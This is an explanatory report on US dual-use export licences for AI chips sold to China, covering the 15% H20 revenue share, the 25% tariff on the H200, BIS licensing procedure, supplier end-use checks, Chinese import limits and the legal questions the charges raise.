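# Revenue-Sharing Export Licences for Dual-Use Technology and Suppliers' Monitoring of End Use

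## How export licences work and where a payment enters

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular company to send a particular item to a particular foreign buyer. Governments require licences for dual-use items, which are goods, programs and technologies with both civilian uses and military or other security-sensitive ones. Examples include encryption software, satellites, supercomputers and the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. US officials have long attached conditions to such licences, and have recently made a share of the sales one of them.

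In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses and polices dual-use exports, approved two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, for sale in China. The terms gave the government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The government collects a 25% import tariff on the stronger chips that followed. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (CRS, 2026) examines that arrangement.

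A revenue-sharing payment is separate from a fee that covers the government's cost of monitoring, and from a duty on the seller to monitor its own customers. A seller can pay the Treasury a percentage of its sales without anyone checking its customers.

### Why states license dual-use exports

The main US statute on dual-use exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its statement of policy, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, permits controls on items that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security, and controls that further US foreign policy. The listed purposes range from stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction to preserving the US military's qualitative lead, but they do not include raising revenue. Officials may use this authority only to further the objectives in the statement.

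Congress also told officials to weigh the effect on the economy, to restrict exports no more than necessary, and to consider that a control one country applies alone works less well when buyers can get the item elsewhere. The result is licensing, a compromise between a total ban and no control. A total ban on AI chips would keep them from the Chinese army but also from every Chinese hospital and retailer, while with no control anybody could buy them. A licence lets officials distinguish between buyers, provided they know who each buyer is and what it will do with the item. Much of what they know comes from the seller.

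### One application, from supplier to delivery

Suppose a US chipmaker (the supplier) has an order from a company that runs data centres in China. The supplier first works out whether it needs a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*, which explains exporters' obligations under the export regulations, this depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what other activities they are involved in. The supplier classifies its own product against a published control list. If it misclassifies the product, it still needs any licence that the correct classification would require.

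The supplier then files an application online. BIS's *Part 748* requires the supplier to name everyone in the transaction. The purchaser is the party abroad that agrees to buy the goods. An intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, takes possession of them on the way. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad that receives the goods, and the end user is the party that receives and finally uses them. One company may be the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user. For AI chips, the supplier must also submit purchase orders, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile.

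An application to export to mainland China usually also needs an end-use statement. Computers that require a licence always need one, and most other controlled goods need one if their total value exceeds $50,000. The importer obtains the statement from China's commerce ministry, where an official signs and seals it. It gives the end user, end use, quantity and value. The supplier may apply for the licence before receiving the statement but may not ship without it. BIS treats the statement as only one factor in its decision, which is prudent because the ministry is part of the government whose armed forces the control targets. A supplier must disclose anything it knows that conflicts with the statement.

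BIS's *Part 750* sets the timetable. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, ask for more information, send it back or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS assumes that a department that doesn't respond has no objection. If they disagree, the case can be escalated through three interagency bodies to the President, and it must be resolved or referred to the President within 90 days. Several things pause these deadlines, including a pre-licence check, in which US officials try to confirm the recipient's identity and reliability and the truth of the application. If the end user or its government blocks the check, BIS takes that into account.

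The reviewers' starting point matters more than the timetable. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the licence unless the applicant overcomes that presumption. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular buyer, item and use without that presumption, but may still refuse. BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips bound for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP, the measure of computing power in US export rules) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The supplier must also certify a list of facts about supply, customers and security. Without the certification,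 the application returns to the presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

If BIS approves the application, the licence covers only the items, uses and parties described in it, up to a stated quantity and value, normally for four years. BIS can add conditions. The supplier is responsible for meeting all of them except those directed at another party, and must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them. BIS can suspend or revoke the licence without notice, and a false statement in the application voids it from the day of issue. When the goods leave, the supplier files the licence number with the government and puts a statement about the permitted destination on the invoice and shipping papers. It keeps its records for five years.

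None of these steps requires a payment, and ECRA forbids any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of an application. Applicants can still bargain with BIS. When it intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant what changes or restrictions, if any, would lead it to reconsider, and it can pause the deadline for a decision while they negotiate. BIS's *Part 764* does allow the bureau, for up to two years, to make payment of a civil penalty a condition of granting or keeping a licence. The charge on the H200 is separate from the licensing process. It is due at customs, when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for the laboratory test they must undergo before going on to China.

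### The sales chain for AI chips

A supplier must name the end user to complete an application, which is often hard because of how AI chips are sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes. A chip designer such as Nvidia sells some chips directly to the final customer. Other customers buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, which put the chips into machines, or through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with final customers. They supply the many resellers around the world, most of which are small.

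The designer loses track of its chips once they reach resellers. It knows the server builder and perhaps the distributor, but the sale that puts the chips in a data centre may be the fourth contract in the chain, between two foreign companies whose records no US firm has a right to inspect. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing every chip through its paperwork is not feasible. They would use documents from a random sample of chips mainly to confirm that US companies and their subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers. They also warn that a determined smuggler can forge the papers.

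A data centre's owner may rent out computing power to tenants, who use the chips over a network without ever holding one. The regulations define an end user as a person abroad who receives the item and ultimately uses it. That definition suits the buyer of a machine tool much better than a cloud tenant, so in the H200 rule BIS asked separately for a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other places.

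The main uncertainty about end use depends on the sale. A licensed H200 shipment to China has a named consignee, and the uncertainty is mostly about who logs in to use the chips. For chips sold to other countries, it starts earlier, with the resellers. The risk there is diversion, which means the movement of an item to a user, place or use that its licence does not allow.

### When a supplier is liable

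How much a supplier must find out depends on how the law defines knowledge. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the export regulations have since 1996 defined it to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will become true. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. Nobody may sell, transport, finance or service an item if they know, in this sense, that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

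BIS publishes guidance on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which cover a customer's identity, ownership and intended use of the product. Under this guidance, a supplier must inquire if it sees a "red flag", a circumstance that should make it suspicious. Examples include a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers, a customer declining routine installation or naming a freight forwarder as the final destination, and a new customer sharing senior managers with a company on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. If the supplier finds an innocent explanation, it may go ahead. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. If there is no red flag and no other rule expressly requires a check, the supplier may rely on what the customer says.

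BIS forbids companies from exploiting this by avoiding red flags: "Do not self-blind." For instance, a company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning the end use. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge.

However, the prohibition protects only information that reaches a company in the normal course of business. It does not require the company to set up new sources of information. A designer that sells to a distributor and receives no customer names has not blocked any information. Avellar and Grunewald therefore find that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are themselves liable under US law, but arresting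 one requires extradition, and inspecting its records generally requires another government's help.

BIS narrows the gap with one red flag, under which it tells suppliers to resolve any uncertainty about an item's ultimate owner or user, particularly where a supplier would typically know. It gives advanced computing items as an example. It is unclear how far this applies to routine sales of servers through a distributor, because the designer often does not know who the ultimate owner or user is in such sales.

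A supplier that holds a licence is more exposed to liability. The text of the ban on acting contrary to a licence does not require knowledge, unlike the ban on dealing in items one knows to be tainted. The supplier's certifications also remain in force after signing, and it must notify BIS as soon as it receives information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to a material change. BIS can impose civil fines and take away a company's right to export. A court can punish wilful violations with a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

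### Who pays for checking, and who gains

Checks take staff time, delay sales and sometimes lose them. If a check keeps chips out of a weapons laboratory, almost all of the benefit goes to the public. The supplier gets a lower risk of being punished or losing its licences. A company that seeks only profit will therefore stop checking when the next check costs more than that reduction in risk is worth to it, even if the check would greatly benefit the public. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), with its small budget and outdated technology, cannot easily do the remaining checks itself.

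A supplier that investigates closely may also take on new obligations. If it finds a red flag it cannot resolve, it has to give up the sale or go to BIS. It may also find that it has already broken the rules. Reporting the violation counts in its favour, but deliberately not reporting a significant one counts against it. Some companies will conclude that they are better off not investigating.

Official estimates include very little of this cost. BIS calculated that the H200 rule would add 28.3 hours of paperwork across about 100 extra applications, or about 17 minutes each. An applicant may be able to fill in a form in that time, but could not find out who rents computing time in a Chinese data centre.

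### Four kinds of price for a licence

Whether a licence does anything about this shortfall depends on what the government asks for in return.

The government may ask for a revenue share, which is a percentage of the value of the licensed sales, such as the 15% on Nvidia's H20 chip. The payment rises with sales, regardless of how much the government spends on checking.

A user fee is a charge matched to the cost of a service the government provides to the payer. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts are less likely to accept a charge as a user fee if it depends on the quantity or value of the goods. For example, it would be a user fee if the government billed a satellite exporter for the hours its monitors spend at the launch.

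A government may also grant a licence in return for a concession in the product. In the 1990s the US government let companies export stronger encryption if they committed to key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the plain text. Nvidia, by contrast, weakened chips for China so that they would not need a licence. It cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to bring the product below the control threshold.

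Finally, the government may add a monitoring term, a licence condition that requires the supplier or buyer to check, record or report who uses an item and how. For example, an H200 applicant must obtain its customer's procedures for preventing remote access by military and other prohibited users, and submit them to BIS.

A single sale can carry both a charge and monitoring terms, as sales of the H200 do. The H200 charge is a 25% tariff, which BIS's rule does not mention. The tariff revenue does not pay for the monitoring checks, and the supplier and its customer bear the cost of those checks in addition to the tariff.

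## The charge on AI chips sold to China

The charge began as an agreement with Nvidia and AMD. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier US limits. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion loss on excess stock and purchase commitments. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, persuaded the President to lift the ban. In return he agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). AMD accepted the same share for its MI308 chip.

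### An agreement without a rule

On 27 August 2025, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales (transcript published by AlphaStreet). Some Chinese customers had licences by then, but Nvidia had not yet shipped them any chips. Kress added that the government had not published a regulation codifying the requirement (Fortune, 2025). No public rule therefore specified whether the 15% applied before or after discounts, when it was due or which office would collect it.

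The August licences also produced little revenue to share. Kress had expected H20 sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in the following quarter if restrictions eased. By early 2026 the licences had brought in about $60 million, 15% of which is $9 million.

It is unclear whether Nvidia ever paid the H20 charge. One reason for doubt is the closed-door testimony that its general counsel, Tim Teter, gave in December 2026, as described by Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Meeks, Teter had objected to the payment (Tom's Hardware, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*) and had warned that Nvidia had no legal or constitutional way to simply hand over profits (The New Republic, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*). Meeks opposes the arrangement, so his summary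 calls for some caution, but it fits with what Kress told investors and would explain why the next charge took a different form.

### From 50% to 25%

In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping of China, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25%, and the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others.

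Huang described the bargaining to members of Congress on 1 December 2026. He said Trump first demanded 50%, Huang proposed 15%, and Trump then settled on 25%, which Huang accepted (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang said he would have preferred a lower figure but that access to China was "a big gift" for Nvidia. He also said the company would pay 25% on its newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars from China, if the government asked.

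The accounts disagree about what the percentage applied to. Cameron refers to proceeds and Meeks to profits, while the Congressional Research Service notes that Trump announced 25% without specifying of what. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a $100 sale leaves about $75 after the direct costs of the product. A 25% charge on that sale would be $25 if applied to revenue and about $18.75 if applied to gross profit.

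Huang also told the members that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom before it got permission to sell the H200. Meeks criticised the gift but gave no evidence that the licences depended on it. The gift was separate from the 25% charge.

BIS released its formal licensing rule for the H200 on 13 January 2026. The next day Trump signed Proclamation 11,002, which imposes the 25% charge as a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The rule and the proclamation both took effect on 15 January. Section 232 lets the President adjust imports that threaten national security, but critics dispute whether it can support a charge of this kind.

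### How the government collects the tariff

The proclamation taxes chips by their technical characteristics and never mentions a licence fee. The tax applies to two narrow ranges, set out in *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. The White House named Nvidia's H200 as an example of the first and AMD's MI325X as an example of the second.

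TSMC makes H200 chips for Nvidia in Taiwan. Shipping them directly from there to a Chinese internet company requires a US licence, because US export controls also cover many goods made abroad. BIS would review an application for a direct shipment under a presumption of denial. Its more lenient case-by-case review is open only to chips that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested.

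Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States before exporting them to China. At the border, the importer declares their value and owes 25% of it. The laboratory then checks their performance, and Nvidia exports them under its licence. Because the government charges for the chips when they enter the country, it does not openly tax their export, which the Constitution forbids.

A laboratory in Taiwan could presumably measure a chip's speed just as well. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that it is widely accepted that the purpose of the detour through the United States is to collect the fee.

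Most American buyers of the same chips owe no tariff. The proclamation exempts imports for US data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary can add exemptions for other domestic uses. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether any chip for domestic use will be subject to the tariff. A few might, because the data centre exemption covers only those with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, and the owner of a smaller one would have to rely on another exemption.

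The tariff and the China licences do not cover exactly the same sales. Mayer Brown points out that a company that brings covered chips into the United States before selling them abroad owes the 25%, even if the customer is in an allied country. Such a company can avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, if the export rules for the customer's country permit it, but a seller to China cannot. The tariff would not apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China, or to the H20, whose performance is well below both ranges. Tom's Hardware estimates in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H20 has about a sixth of the H200's performance.

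### How a tariff differs from a share of sales

The 25% is charged on the value declared at the border. News reports often describe it as a cut of Nvidia's sales, but the two would be equal only if the declared value matched the price the Chinese customer pays.

Suppose Nvidia pays $5,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $20,000. (Both figures are invented, but the ratio is roughly Nvidia's company-wide one.) A 25% share of revenue would be $5,000. A 25% tariff would also be $5,000 if the importer declares the customer's price as the chip's value, but $1,250, or about 6% of the sale price, if it declares what Nvidia paid. The value depends on which transaction the importer bases the declaration on, and an importer prefers the lower value where the law gives it a choice.

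The two charges also fall due at different times. A company owes a revenue share only after it makes a sale, but it owes the tariff when it imports the chips, even if the customer later cancels or the Chinese authorities turn the shipment away. If a sale collapsed, the government would lose money along with Nvidia under a revenue share, whereas under the tariff the importer would bear the loss. This risk is real for H200s, many of which have failed to reach their buyers in mainland China.

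### Who bears the cost, and where the money goes

An importer can try to recover a tariff by raising its prices, but how much it recovers depends on what else its customers could buy. In its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers and did not expect to in future.

Nvidia can probably afford the 25% tariff. If an H200 earned the company's usual margin and customs taxed it at its full selling price, a $100 sale would leave $50 after $25 in production costs and $25 in tariff. The figure may be lower because demand for the H200 has weakened, but a seller with margins this high has good reason to accept the charge rather than abandon the sale. A company with a 20% margin would lose money on every chip taxed at full price.

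Customs duties go to the US Treasury, while Congress funds BIS, which has to check the licences. According to Mayer Brown, the fiscal 2026 spending bill set aside at least $10 million for BIS to enforce restrictions on who uses advanced chips and for what. That sum does not depend on H200 sales.

### What Nvidia sold

The first H200 licence came in February 2026, and Nvidia said it allowed only small amounts to go to specific customers. By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, and had approved Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors.

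The licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 are hard to reconcile with "small amounts". Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia H200s, of which Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy about 75,000. AMD had approval to sell similar quantities of its own chips to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The records listed the orders as approved but "not shipped".

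Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, gave Congress a similar account on 14 July, saying that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that he said "very few" had arrived in China, including Hong Kong. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter that ended on 26 July are consistent with this. Licensed shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue of $89 billion, though they could still have been worth almost $890 million.

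The first sizeable deliveries to the mainland came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s. That is enough to train a serious AI model, although leading US laboratories use systems at least ten times as large.

Sales then rose sharply. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2% of its total revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The Hopper generation of chips includes the H200, but Nvidia did not disclose the H200's share of these sales, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped these shipments.

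Many of the chips may have gone no further than Hong Kong. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there for permission to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. That count is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in sales. If the sales covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's normal price. At an assumed price of $25,000, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales by 25 October, or perhaps the Hong Kong count is too high. The count is slightly more than the number of H200s that BIS had approved by May. The $2.4 billion is more reliable because Nvidia reported it to investors, whereas the count comes from press reporting.

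### What the tariff may have raised

A reasonable first estimate of the tariff on Nvidia's sales in the October quarter is $600 million, which is 25% of $2.4 billion. The same calculation gives no more than about $220 million for the previous quarter. Both estimates are based on company sales, and only customs receipts could confirm them.

The amount could be well below $600 million. If the importer declared production cost rather than selling price, and the H200 cost Nvidia the usual quarter of its price to make, the tariff would come to about $150 million. No tariff would have been due on any H20s among the Hopper sales. Under US customs law, companies can also often reclaim duty on goods they later export (known as drawback), which here would cancel most of the charge. Nvidia has complained that it cannot pass the tariff on, which suggests that it does not expect a refund.

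Receipts could also be higher, because the tariff applies to imports, not completed sales. If 600,000 H200s did pass through the United States on their way to Hong Kong, Nvidia owed the tariff on all of them, including those it had not yet counted as sold. The tariff would total $1.5 billion for every $10,000 of declared value per chip. The $600 million also excludes anything AMD paid.

The range therefore runs from perhaps $150 million to more than $1 billion. Even the high end would be small compared with Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion in the October quarter alone.

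### Beijing's limits on imports

A US licence permits a sale, but the Chinese government decides whether the chips may enter the country. It began discouraging purchases before the 25% tariff existed. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. State media called the chip unsafe and outdated, and the government barred foreign AI chips from data centres it funds. Nvidia reportedly halted H20 production.

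The H200 met similar resistance. In January 2026, as the US rule took effect, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s. Officials called in Chinese technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless they had to, according to Mayer Brown. For about eight months the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, approved no orders.

China then set up its own licensing system, under which the commission now considers each purchase separately. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the commission was letting in about 10,000 chips per company and requiring most of the rest of each firm's US-licensed allowance to stay outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. A sale therefore needs both US and Chinese permission, and in 2026 Chinese permission was usually harder to get.

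Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic processors and depend less on US technology. But they still need some Nvidia chips because Huawei, the main domestic supplier, does not make enough. In a leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, tells investors that he asked for 200,000 Huawei chips to train a new model and got 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. The Financial Times reported, citing an unnamed source, that Chinese companies increasingly run finished models on domestic chips but still train new ones on Nvidia's. By admitting Nvidia's H200 in small batches, Beijing eases the shortage of training chips while leaving Huawei most of the market.

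The tariff does little to explain why sales were so low. Nvidia absorbed the whole amount, so the tariff gave Chinese buyers no reason to buy fewer chips. Nvidia does not seem to have held chips back because of the cost, either. In the six months to July 2026, the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, it recorded a $0.4 billion loss on H200 stock and purchase commitments as demand fell. It also told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the chips it was licensed to sell. The H20, which carried a 15% charge that Nvidia may never have paid, also sold poorly.

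Sales in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how a 25% charge affects exports. They would be better evidence if Beijing lifted its limits. Huang estimated the Chinese market that Nvidia had left behind at about $100 billion a year, roughly ten times the annual rate of its licensed sales in the October quarter.

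## Whether the law allows a charge for an export licence

Three rules could make the charge on chips bound for China unlawful. ECRA forbids fees in connection with licence applications, the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Section 232 allows a tariff only as a way to "adjust" imports. No court appears to have ruled on the charge by early December 2026. A ruling would depend largely on whether judges considered the charge's practical effect or only its form as an import tariff separate from BIS's licensing.

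### The ban on licence fees

The US Code provides that "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for a licence or other authorisation under the export regulations. The ban has no exception for reasonable fees or for fees that another agency collects.

The 15% payment of August 2025 is hard to reconcile with that sentence. Trump told reporters that he had asked Huang to "pay us as a country something" in return for releasing the H20 from the restrictions. The best defence is that the payment was a side deal. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, a BIS official said the licences did not list the payment as a condition, and some of the bureau's lawyers learned of it from the press. A defender could add that the ban concerns applications, whereas Nvidia would owe the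 15% only after it had received a licence and made a sale. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing in the Biden administration, called the legal authority "murky" even for a side deal.

The legality of the 25% tariff is less clear. The Congressional Research Service notes that "in connection with" arguably covers a fee charged under another statute, as long as it relates to an export licence. Dong (2026), a former litigator who works for a legal advocacy group, goes further in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, arguing that the duty is still the price of a licence and that the government merely moved its collection from BIS to customs.

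The government can argue that the tariff and the licence are independent, because the tariff also applies to chips imported for resale to allies but not to American-made chips sold to China. Both cases are mostly theoretical, though, because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and sellers can ship it directly to an ally.

The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the fee ban. The ban is also harder to enforce in court because ECRA exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. Dong argues that courts can still intervene when an agency plainly violates a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, and that the plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS could not identify one. The fee ban looks like such a prohibition, but the violation is less plain if a judge must first decide whether "in connection with" extends to a tariff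 under another law. The argument is therefore stronger against the 15% share than against the tariff.

### The ban on taxing exports

Under the Constitution's Export Clause, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The framers included it to reassure Southern states, which feared that Northern states would tax their exports. Congress could repeal the fee ban, but it cannot authorise a tax on exports.

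The Supreme Court reads the clause broadly. It has struck down taxes on the shipping documents for exported goods and on marine insurance for export voyages, because it considers them part of exporting. It has also held that a tax on goods in export transit is invalid even if the same tax applies to domestic goods. But it let a tax on the net income of all corporations apply to a company that mainly exported, because the tax did not single out exports.

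Ilya Somin, a law professor, argued on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that the 15% share "surely qualifies" as an export tax. But Nvidia's H20s may not fit the clause's phrase "from any State", because they come from Taiwan and could go to China without passing through the United States. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the constitutional case weaker for such chips but notes that the fee ban would still apply. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* also highlights the phrase. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the clause covers goods that a US company ships from abroad.

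The constitutional objection is stronger for the H200, because the detour for testing means that Nvidia exports it from an American state.

It helps the government's case that the importer owes the tariff when the chips arrive, whether or not they are later exported. Critics reply that the chips are imported only to be re-exported. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the tariff as covering chips "not intended for use in the United States". *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax* (Fritz, 2026) says the tariff closely resembles an export tax in its economic effect, but not in its legal form. The Supreme Court wrote in 1876 that judges deciding whether a charge is an export tax must "regard things rather than names".

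A judge would have to decide whether a chip can already be in the course of exportation from the United States on the day it arrives from Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain. The domestic exemptions are probably the main weakness in the government's case, because if almost everyone who owes the tariff exports to China, it is hard to argue that the tariff has nothing to do with exporting.

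The Supreme Court relied on the Export Clause in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. It held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President "regulate" imports and exports in an emergency, does not authorise tariffs. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), the Court reasoned that if "regulate" included taxing, the act would also authorise taxes on exports and so be partly unconstitutional. The case did not concern the chip tariff, but it gives little reason to expect the Court to relax the clause.

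### When a charge counts as a user fee

The government may still charge exporters for services it provides to them. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), which concerned the Harbor Maintenance Tax. Companies paid 0.125% of the value of the commercial cargo they shipped through American ports, and the money went into a trust fund for maintaining and developing harbours. United States Shoe paid the tax on goods it exported between April and June 1994 and then sued for a refund. The government argued that the tax was really a user fee, but all nine justices sided with the company.

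The Court took its test from *Pace v. Burgess*, an 1876 case about tobacco. Exported tobacco was exempt from a federal tax, and Congress required exporters to put a stamp on each package to prevent fraud. A stamp cost 25 cents at first and 10 cents later. The Court upheld the charge because the price did not vary with the quantity or value of the tobacco in the package and was not excessive given the cost of running the exemption and preventing fraud.

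The Court struck down the harbour tax because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much the exporter uses the port. Port use depends on factors such as the ship's size, how long it stays and whether it needs a dredged channel. Under the tax, a small ship full of watches could owe more than a huge one full of gravel. The Court held that a lawful fee must "fairly match" the exporter's use of the service. The government pointed out that the Court had once accepted a fee of 1.5% on awards from an international claims tribunal. The justices answered that the earlier case had arisen under a less strict part of the Constitution.

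If a court found that the 25% tariff was in substance a charge on exports, the tariff would fail this test by a wide margin. On a chip declared at $20,000, the harbour tax would have been $25, while the tariff is $5,000. If the chip's value doubled, so would the tariff, even though the laboratory would run the same tests and BIS would review the same paperwork. One appeals judge would have upheld the harbour tax because it paid for harbours, but the tariff money goes to the Treasury. The administration does not appear to have claimed that the tariff is a user fee.

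A charge for inspections would stand a much better chance in court. Suppose BIS sent two inspectors to a Chinese data centre for a week and billed the exporter $40,000 (an invented figure) for their pay and travel. The same work would produce the same bill whether the chips were worth $10 million or $100 million. This charge would resemble the one for the tobacco stamp, which also paid for a safeguard against fraud. The Court said in 1998 that its ruling left room for fees of this kind, a point the US Department of Justice stressed in its *Thomson v. United States* filing. A fixed fee per chip would be riskier because the total would rise with quantity, but the government could defend it if every chip took about the same time to check.

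ECRA may still forbid the inspection fee, because its ban covers any fee, including one that only recovers costs. A fee that BIS charged an applicant for a pre-licence check would almost certainly be connected with considering the application. A fee for an inspection after delivery is less clearly connected, because BIS would already have decided the application. But if the applicant had to promise to pay in order to get the licence, the connection would be hard to deny. Congress could remove the problem by amending ECRA, and the payments that satellite exporters make for government monitors are a precedent.

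### Whether the tariff "adjusts" imports

Section 232 applies when the Commerce Secretary finds that a product is entering the country in quantities or under circumstances that threaten national security. The President may then "adjust the imports". This power clearly includes tariffs. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that it covers fees on import licences, and in *Learning Resources* the Court described Section 232 as authorising duties, unlike the emergency statute. Critics dispute whether this particular tariff adjusts imports at all.

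According to the proclamation, the Secretary found that the United States makes too few chips and depends on foreign ones. A tariff aimed at that problem would make foreign chips more expensive for American buyers, but this one exempts most or all of them. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that computer processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the country in the first half of 2026 and that importers paid hardly any tariff on them. Hsiao attributes this to the data-centre exemption, though the newest chips are too powerful to fall within the tariff's two narrow ranges anyway. The H200s that do incur the tariff enter the country only because BIS requires the laboratory test. On this view, as the Congressional Research Service puts it, the government is "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The timing also looks awkward, since Trump struck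 the first deal with the chipmakers about four months before the Secretary reported.

Supporters can point to the purpose stated in the proclamation. The National Law Review describes the duty as meant for imports that do not help build up the US technology supply chain. Exempting American data centres fits that purpose. A company could also avoid the tariff on sales to China by making its chips in the United States, though Fritz notes that no American factory can currently make the H200 or AMD's MI325X.

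The government's better argument is that courts rarely second-guess a President on Section 232. Harrell (2026) writes in *Trump's New Tariffs Expand the Boundaries of Section 232* that courts have given presidents wide latitude to decide both what threatens national security and how to respond. Judges generally ask only whether the President has clearly misconstrued the statute. A Congressional Research Service (2026) report on tariffs discusses whether that lenient standard will last after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. *Learning Resources* did not settle the matter, because the opinion did not directly address the President's tariff powers under other statutes, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Of the three rules, Section 232 probably gives the government its best chance.

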